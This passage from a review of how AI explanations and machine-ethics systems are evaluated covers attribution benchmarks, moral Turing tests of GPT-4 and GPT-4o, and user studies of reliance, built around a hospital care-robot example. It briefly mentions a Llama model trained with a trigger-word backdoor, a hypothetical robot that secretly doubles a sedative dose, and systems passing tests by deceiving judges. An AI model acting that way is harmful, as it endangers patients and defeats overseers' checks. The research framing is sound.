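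*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similarly poor result for three methods, including Integrated Gradients. The network retrained with 70% of the pixels removed was still as accurate as the original.

ROAR has other problems. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that it tests new networks rather than the one someone wants to explain, so it mainly tests whether a method finds useful features in the data. Suppose an explanation correctly reports that the care robot's network relies on darkness. A tester removes darkness from the ward records and retrains the network, which learns to use the clock instead and is just as accurate. The correct explanation would then get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

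*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network retrained on images with pixels removed can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If an explanation of a bird photograph marks exactly the bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which the network can still identify the bird.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry explanations. Consistent with this, an experiment in the 2021 paper tested the suspicion that two rival methods were ahead only because their maps were smoother. Smoothing the map from the paper's own method raised its score to about the same level. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so this increase can't reflect faithfulness.

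### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a much weaker requirement, that an explanation of a network should change if the network changes. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels.

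Some methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines of objects. Its pictures barely changed after the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers.

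Passing a randomization-based sanity check means little, because an explanation made of random numbers would also change every time and pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative maps easily got high scores. They also found that failing is weaker evidence against an explanation method than it seems. After the upper layers are scrambled, the strongest signals from the lower layers still tend to have the most influence on the output, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely.

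### Toolkits, and tests of the metrics

Several toolkits make such tests easy to run. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones. OpenXAI applies explanation methods to trained models on real datasets and can also generate artificial data. Quantus collects over 30 metrics, but users have to supply their own data. M4 covers several metrics, data types and kinds of model, with a focus on faithfulness.

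A user of a toolkit with 30 metrics still has to decide which ones to trust. On tabular data, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness and found that they disagree, just as explanation methods do.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests a metric of explanation quality by disturbing the input or the network. The metric's scores should hardly change after a tiny disturbance and should change a lot after a drastic one. A metric could meet both of these sensible requirements and still consistently give blurry maps higher scores. To detect that, researchers need cases where they know what the explanation should be.

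### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used computer graphics to make test cases with known answers. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and rendered 50,500 pictures. Because they controlled the graphics, they could delete a beak and show the background behind it. They also included birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so a bird without a beak was not a new kind of input for the network.

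They measured a part's importance by removing it and recording how far the network's score for the species fell. They then checked, among other things, whether each explanation ranked the parts correctly, found all the parts that mattered, and changed appropriately when they asked about a different species. In all, they tested 24 combinations of method and network.

The published score for ranking the parts is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation with the measured importances, so ranking the parts at random would score 0.5, not 0. In each cell below, the first number is the overall score and the second is ρ, calculated from the published figures. RISE covers the picture with many random masks, and Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by the slope.

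| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.58 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.02 |

Despite an overall score of 0.81, Integrated Gradients ranked the parts barely better than chance on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues call this a weakness of every method they examined. The order of the methods also changes between networks. Grad-CAM, for example, leads on VGG16 but comes third on ViT-B/16. Its lead on VGG16 is too small to matter, since retraining a network could change an overall score by up to 0.039.

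BagNet, a network designed to judge small patches of a picture separately and add up the results, had the best overall score, 0.90. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to similar patches in training pictures, was also designed to be understandable, but its ρ was −0.52. Of 1,000 matches it made between patches and training pictures, only 510 paired the same part of a bird. LIME gave no importance scores in this experiment, so two of the three components of its overall score were entered as zero, and the published figure of about 0.3 is not a real result.

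Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of importance assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do. With only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations, two or three parts will often be enough to identify a bird. Removing the beak may then change the network's output little because the tail gives the same information. This is the same problem as in the example of the two signs of pain.

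### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues built the networks themselves. They set the internal numbers by hand so that each network did one simple thing, such as adding up its inputs or applying a logical "or". Each network serves as a unit test, which is a programmer's term for a small check of one behaviour. The table gives the average squared error of several methods on these networks, where 0 is perfect. Errors can be compared only within a column. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline, but it works backwards through the network's layers.

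| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | Zero is meaningful | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
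| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |

Every method here explains a weighted sum perfectly, but their results differ on the other networks. Input × Gradient fails when zero is meaningful, because it gives any input of zero a score of zero. If a heart monitor reads 0, that is the most important fact about the patient, but this method would give it no importance.

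The tests also exposed a programming mistake in a widely used software library, which a hospital using the library would have had no reason to suspect. Lee and colleagues ran the library's version of DeepLIFT on a network with some irrelevant inputs and found an average error of 62.9. After they corrected a step that the library applied in the wrong place, the error was 0.

But some of the errors in the table come from the definition of the right answer. Suppose the robot's alert score is the number of hours a dose is overdue, multiplied by 3 for a critical medicine and by 1 for any other. A critical dose two hours overdue scores 6. Lee and colleagues' formula for this kind of network first removes the hours, which takes the score from 6 to 0, and then removes "critical", which leaves it at 0. Under this definition, the correct attributions are therefore 6 for the hours and 0 for the type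 of medicine.

Shapley values, which average over both orders, give 4 to the hours and 2 to the type of medicine. The test counts this as an error, although most people would say it mattered that the medicine was critical. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients score perfectly in this column because they agree with the testers' formula.

For the logical "or", Lee and colleagues instead divide the credit equally among the features that are true, because removing them one at a time would give none of them any credit. This rule seems reasonable, but others are possible.

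### The same birds as silhouettes and curves

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the bird experiment to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then traced each outline and recorded its distance from the centre, which made a time series. They also trained a network on a table with three numerical features. Across these they tested nine methods, and measured how closely the attributions matched the correct ones on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

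| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE (derives rules from similar cases) | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows (Shapley values for stretches of time) | – | 0.424 | – |

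No method did well on everything. On silhouettes, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation from picture to picture, which had a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the leading methods. LIME had the worst score in that column but the best on another measure, which tests whether a method can tell relevant areas of the picture from irrelevant ones. LIME scored 0.93 on this measure, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. LIME had received the picture already divided into regions, which helped it ignore the background.

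KernelSHAP scored 0.007 on time series, but the researchers had it treat each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature and, to save computing time, gave it only a small set of reference cases. A user willing to run it for longer might get a much better result, so the score doesn't show that KernelSHAP is useless for such data.

The gradient scored near-perfectly because the test measured almost exactly what a gradient does. Each feature in the table could take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the test "removed" a feature by lowering it one step and recording the change in output. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP scored lower because they measured each feature's effect relative to a baseline of zero.

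Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct importance of a part as f(x) minus the value of f with that part removed. For the robot with two signs of pain, the correct importance of each sign would therefore be 0. Occlusion would be right and Shapley values wrong, whereas the equal-credit rule for a logical "or" in *XAI-Units* would give the opposite result. A benchmark with known answers can show how well a method answers one precisely stated question, but someone still has to decide whether the nurse or the daughter is asking that question.

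### Methods that look inside the network

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tests two abilities of interpretability methods. The first is finding the parts of a language model that carry out a task. The testers keep the parts a method selects, replace the activity of the rest with activity from a different input, and check whether the model can still do the task.

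The second is finding where the model stores a piece of information. For the care robot, a researcher might claim to have found the pattern that represents "the dose is overdue". A tester would run the network on one patient whose dose is overdue and one whose dose is not, copy the pattern from the first run into the second, and see whether the robot behaves as if the second patient's dose were overdue.

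On this second task, methods that learned from labelled examples did best. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained without labels to break a model's activity into many simple features, did no better than the model's individual units. This was disappointing, since researchers had developed sparse autoencoders largely because individual units are hard to interpret.

Developers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the model's activity from only a few features at a time. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on a wider set of tests and found that gains on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. One design that did slightly worse on the usual measures was much better at separating concepts.

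*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept inside a model and of steering the model towards it. A very simple method did well at detection. It takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. For steering, no method beat asking for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

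The steering result should not count heavily against these methods as explanations, because a prompt can make a care robot talk more about autonomy without showing why it notified the doctor. The detection test also relies on labels for the text rather than the network, so a pattern could pass by tracking every mention of pain even if it had no influence on the robot's decision.

### From built models to large ones

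The networks in these tests are small or artificial, so a method that works on them may not work on the network in a care robot. Hesse and colleagues accept that cartoon birds don't present all the difficulties of real photographs, but consider the test valuable as long as even the networks trained on it are hard to explain. A method that fails on a simple network can also succeed on a more complicated one, as Lee and colleagues found when they trained ordinary networks to do the same jobs as their hand-built ones.

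The hand-built network exaggerated a weakness of Integrated Gradients. When one feature cancelled another, the method's error was 0.175 on that network but only 0.060 on the trained one. The error of Shapley value sampling rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so its clear advantage disappeared. Lee and colleagues suspect that their hand-built network concentrated the cancellation in a few places where the gradient became zero, while the trained network spread it over many units.

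A method that succeeds on one model may also fail on another. In another experiment, they trained a small language model from the Llama family to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt. In a version trained to respond especially reliably, removing one word at a time gave all the attribution to the trigger word, a perfect score of 1. In a version that behaved more like a normal language model, the same method scored 0.078. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, which is some reassurance for anyone choosing between them, but even the best method largely failed to identify the trigger in the second version.

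The comparison is confounded because the second model responded to the trigger less reliably, and other words may really have mattered more. The trained networks raise a similar doubt. Lee and colleagues scored explanations of these networks against the answers for the intended behaviour, so if a network had learned that behaviour imperfectly, a faithful explanation would look wrong.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* so that each step of a known algorithm takes place in a known part of the network. The networks are still small, but their internal numbers resemble those of an ordinary trained network more closely than hand-set numbers do.

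A hospital could ask its robot's supplier to train a copy of the network on altered ward records in which alerts depend only on darkness. If an explanation method reported that the copy was responding to pain, the hospital would have good reason not to trust the method's explanation of the original. If the method identified darkness, that would be encouraging, but the original might depend on something less obvious, which the method could miss.

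## Experiments with human judges and users

A nurse may misread or fail to act on an explanation even if it correctly reports that the care robot's network relies on darkness. Researchers can only find this out by giving people explanations and recording what they do. People also judge systems' moral answers. For about a quarter of the entries in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey, the builders compared their system's output with the verdicts of laypeople or experts.

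### The moral Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer passes if a judge who questions it can't tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the judge tries to tell a machine from a person by what each says about morality. In another version, the judge reads descriptions of what each did, with any clues about the machine's body removed. In the case of the refused dose, the judge might read how a nurse and the care robot each handled the same patient.

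A machine could fail this test by behaving too well. If the nurse loses her temper at the third refusal and the robot never does, the judge will easily spot the robot. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which the judge says which of the two is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

The result of a comparative test depends on which person the robot is compared with, since almost any robot would do well against a bad enough nurse. Counting wins can also hide rare disasters. A robot that is slightly more patient than the nurse in 99 cases but secretly doubles a sedative dose in the hundredth would win 99 to 1.

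### GenEth and the five ethicists

The Andersons evaluated GenEth with their Ethical Turing Test, which doesn't involve any attempt to pass as human. GenEth is their program for working out ethical principles from cases through a dialogue with an ethicist. In *GenEth* (2018), they report that five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, including medication reminders, and that they compared these answers with those of the learned principles.

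The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But one of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 23 and 22, an average of 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from cases that the program had used to learn its principles, so only about 11 questions tested it on new cases.

The project's ethicist and the program gave identical answers, so the other four ethicists disagreed with each of them equally often. The program was therefore a perfect substitute for that one ethicist on these questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar point about the Andersons' earlier program MedEthEx, which needs a definite answer for every training case and so can't learn from two trainers who disagree. Its advice approximates that of one particular ethicist.

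The Andersons thought they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might work, but it would also make the test easier in the way that Snoswell and colleagues criticise, because everyone would already know from the questions what matters.

### Rating GPT-4 without knowing it

For almost a quarter of a century, nobody seems to have run the tests that Allen, Varner and Zinser described in a systematic way. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran modified versions of both. They recruited a sample of American adults chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286 of them. (The abstract gives 299.)

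Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Some actions were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a university student had written the other. The participants compared the passages on ten qualities without knowing that a computer had written any of them. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested an AI.

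The table shows, for eight of the qualities, how many more times out of ten the average participant chose GPT-4's passage than the student's:

| Quality | Average lead for GPT-4, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
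| More compassionate | −0.01 |

All these leads except the last were statistically significant, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. GPT-4's largest leads were in intelligence and rationality, and its lead in virtue was only about one pair in ten. The researchers found no significant difference in how biased or emotional the passages seemed.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the guesses were right about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a passage about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the high quality of GPT-4's passages may have revealed their source, but 70% of participants mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned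 length.

The length of the passages also makes the quality ratings harder to interpret. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. However, the researchers gave the students an advantage by picking the best answers from a class of 68 but using GPT-4's first answer each time.

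The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, so outperforming them doesn't show that GPT-4 is an expert. Also, few people need advice on whether armed robbery is wrong. Passages that condemn the same robbery can differ only in how well they explain why it was wrong, whereas advice about the refused painkiller could also recommend the wrong action.

### GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

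Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), which first appeared as a preprint. They used The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. They ran two studies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

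In the first study, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's, though the differences were small. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. As in the GPT-4 experiment, people didn't know while rating that some of the advice came from an AI, but they could often identify it when asked.

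The Decoder adds that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. This may explain part of its lead, since a reader who writes in about a family quarrel may well prefer the warmer reply. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

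Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4 came out. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters included 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

When people rated one piece of advice at a time, their ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's advice didn't differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's on a seven-point scale, so any advantage for Appiah was probably small. When people had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

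Most of that preference came from the public, who chose GPT-4 in 59.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for the business students. The experts chose it in 55.5%, but only 11 made this comparison. Under the researchers' statistical model, the result is compatible with a typical expert choosing GPT-4 between about 34% and 75% of the time, so it does not show that ethicists consider GPT-4 Appiah's equal.

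Experts may not be better judges anyway, since the philosophers in Kilov and colleagues' experiment did no better than the public.

### How the source changes the verdict

A hospital would normally tell its patients and nurses that advice comes from a machine, so ratings without labels may not predict how they will react. Meincke and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 642 people, whom they randomly divided into three groups:

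| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled by source | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 53.7% |

The last two groups read the same advice and answered the same question, so the label itself must have lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points. This comparison separates people's reaction to the source from their reaction to the text.

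The first two groups are harder to compare because Meincke and colleagues asked the first whom they would prefer to receive advice from and the second which advice was more useful. They conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they have seen how good it is, but the change of question could account for some of the difference. In four dilemmas, people liked the AI less after seeing its advice. These tended to be less emotional cases, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, where Appiah said clearly what to do and GPT-4 was more abstract. A nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor might also find advice like GPT-4's too abstract.

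In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied who people think wrote an answer when they aren't told. They showed 153 people answers to moral dilemmas and everyday problems, written either by humans or by one of two older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants earned five cents for each author they identified correctly. They were right 64% of the time with the older of the two and 71% with the newer, whose answers were often more formal and repetitive.

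Another 77 people saw the older model's answers after GPT-3.5 had shortened them and added typing errors. They found the machine harder to detect but still did better than chance. They still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, even though the errors were now about equally common in the human and machine answers. None of these changes affected the moral quality of the model's judgement, which suggests that the original moral Turing test largely measures something other than that quality.

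People also agreed less with answers that they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. However, they recorded these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so people may instead have decided that a person wrote an answer because they liked it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels at random, and they also found a fairly modest bias against AI.

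When answers are grouped by their actual source, people preferred the newer model's answers to human ones in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the footbridge version of the trolley problem. They may have preferred its verdicts rather than its reasoning. The model approved of fewer sacrifices in these dilemmas than people did, and participants may also have been reluctant to kill anyone. The measure of agreement can't separate these explanations because it combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification.

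### Imitation and persuasion

Arnold and Scheutz rejected the moral Turing test years before anyone ran these experiments. They think imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morality, because a system can pass by deceiving the judge, or pass even though its reasoning is poor. Copying people could even make a machine behave worse than it could otherwise. They prefer verification, in which designers make the system's reasoning transparent enough to check that it reliably leads to the right behaviour.

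*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) defends a role for Turing's idea and criticizes Arnold and his colleagues for rejecting the moral Turing test in one place and discussing how to align machines with human values in another, without connecting the two. On its reading of Turing, a machine that goes undetected in conversation has shown minimal alignment by following the norms of conversation. That seems right, but it is far from showing that the machine would treat a patient well. In the continuing philosophical dispute, Bohn defended the moral test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied the following year.

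The experiments support Arnold and Scheutz's objection about detection, since a few typing errors can change the result. The comparative test avoids that objection because judges don't have to mistake the machine for a person, but a persuasive answer can still sway them. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier warns that people's higher ratings of AI advice don't show that it is sounder. Maier's team found that language models favoured inaction even more strongly than people do, and had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people didn't have. A reader who sees one well-written answer at a time can't detect either bias.

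A care robot biased towards inaction would tend to wait when a patient refuses his painkiller, and it could justify each decision to wait with a thoughtful paragraph about autonomy. A judge who read only these justifications might rate the robot very highly. To find the bias, a tester would have to ask both whether the robot should notify the doctor and whether it should refrain from doing so, then compare the answers.

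In experiments by Wolff, both altruistic and egoistic advice affected people's moral decisions, and advice from an AI was as persuasive as advice from a human. When AI and human advice conflicted, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. Measuring the effect on decisions is closer to what a hospital needs than a rating is, but selfish advice can shift decisions in a direction that many people would call worse. Influence on decisions therefore doesn't measure how good advice is either.

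### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers who test explanations have an advantage over those who test moral advice, because they can ask a person to predict what the model will do and then run the model to check the prediction.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used this approach in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on models that classified text or tables of data. Participants predicted the model's output before and after studying explanations of other examples. In a second test, they saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal included as many cases where the model was wrong as cases where it was right, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

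In the experiments, explanations clearly helped people in very few cases. LIME helped them predict the behavior of models of tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them. For example, the patient's daughter may find a chart of the robot's reasons clear but still be unable to say what the robot would do at noon.

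*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. The versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

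People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better but didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for example on an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. A readable rule for the care robot could have the same drawback if a nurse concentrated on the arithmetic and didn't notice that the patient was asleep.

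### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73% of the time.

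The clinicians then saw predictions from a model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations as well, in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For half of these cases, the researchers deliberately used biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy, in percentage points, were:

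| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. Clinicians using a biased model were about two points more accurate with heat maps than without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. The clinicians judged written cases rather than treating patients, so the effect could be different on real wards.

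Explanations have worked better in other experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Julian Senoner, Simon Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers and radiologists either an AI's prediction alone or the prediction with a heat map. The heat map improved the workers' accuracy at finding faulty products by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 points.

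The results may differ because some heat maps were easier for people to check than others. A worker can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect, but a clinician who sees a highlighted lung can't tell whether the model was responding to an infection or to the patient's age. Similarly, if the robot explains that a patient's last dose wears off at nine, a nurse can check his chart, whereas an importance score of 0.6 for "painkiller" gives her nothing to check.

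Pooled evidence also gives little reason to expect a general benefit from explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this result. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so it is consistent with gains for the factory workers and none for the clinicians.

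Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, whose explanations are much more fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A hospital might therefore benefit more from a robot that links to the medication chart than from one that writes a longer explanation.

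### When more trust makes decisions worse

Greater reliance can be good or bad depending on how often the machine is right. Suppose a nurse sees a hundred of the robot's alerts and has to decide whether each one needs a doctor. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of the correct alerts and 40% of the mistaken ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the correct alerts and 65% of the mistaken ones. Her number of correct decisions would be:

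| Correct alerts from the robot | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 7 = 83 |
| 60 out of 100 | 51 + 24 = 75 | 57 + 14 = 71 |

In each sum, the first number is how many correct alerts she accepts and the second is how many mistaken alerts she rejects. The same explanations help her with the better robot and harm her with the worse one. In both cases, she catches fewer of the robot's mistakes and might report that the explanations increased her trust.

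An experiment can show this only if it includes mistaken alerts, scores them separately and compares nurses who see alerts with explanations to nurses who see the same alerts without explanations. Jabbour and colleagues' design meets these conditions. If the nurses also record a decision before they see the alert, researchers can tell whether it led them to fix a mistake, led them to make one or made no difference. A questionnaire about trust can't show any of this, but a hospital may still want one because nurses who distrust a good robot will ignore it.

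Moral advice is harder to test this way, since there may be no agreed answer about the refused painkiller. But testers can still plant errors that don't depend on a disputed verdict. They could give nurses several equally polished pieces of advice, including one that gets the time of the last dose wrong and one that recommends hiding the tablet in the patient's dinner. If the nurses rated these two as highly as the rest, their ratings would mostly reflect the writing. None of the comparisons with students or with Appiah included such a check, so their high ratings for GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't show whether the raters would have noticed bad advice.

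## Whether the moral reasons a system gives are its real reasons

A nurse can check the care robot's advice against the patient's chart, but she can't check whether the reasons it gives influenced its choice. If a language model controls the robot, high ratings for its explanation wouldn't show that they did, because the model could cite the patient's pain in the same words whether the pain or the dark room had caused the alert.

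### A roadmap for testing moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for finding out whether a language model has moral competence or only moral performance. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news service that a system can "perform well but not understand" (UAB Reporter, 2026).

The distinction matters to a hospital in cases it hasn't tested, such as refusals at noon if every test took place in the evening. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

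*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three obstacles that the roadmap identifies. In the best known, the facsimile problem, testers can't easily tell whether a model is working through a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text. Moore and Gottlieb use a picture of Clever Hans in their course slides, *Moral evaluations*. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unconscious movements.

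Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Moral verdicts depend on many interacting considerations, and any real case also contains irrelevant facts. In UAB Reporter's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable for a surprise party, and whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't matter.

The remaining obstacle is pluralism, which two sources describe differently. UAB Reporter reports that morality varies between cultures and areas of life, so testers may need separate tests for different cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* attributes the difficulty to the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one. Separate tests would help with cultural variation, but they wouldn't give a model a stable perspective if it lacks one.

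Haas and colleagues want to address the facsimile problem with adversarial tests, using new questions designed to trip up a model that relies on familiar patterns. Their example involves artificial insemination, and Moore and Gottlieb present a pair of cases on a similar theme. A man is infertile and doesn't know it, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's informed consent.

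A model that matches patterns might condemn both as incest. Some people would object to the clinic donation too, so the verdict alone is weak evidence of pattern matching. But if the model objects to the donation because the husband was deceived, it has given a reason that applies only to the other story.

Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details of the same case. For the refused dose, a tester could change whether the man understands how much pain he will be in, and separately change the day of the week. A competent model should respond to the first change and ignore the second. An adversarial question can expose a model that only imitates moral competence, while a long series of appropriate responses to such changes would be evidence that the model is competent.

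Before drawing conclusions from either test, the tester has to rule out brittleness. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a short reply. They recommend running each scenario with several wordings and formats.

Even perfect results wouldn't satisfy everyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides wonders whether humans could prove their own competence by the same standard. A hospital can set that dispute aside and ask the narrower question of whether the facts the robot cites are the ones that changed its decision.

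### When the trace is the reasoning

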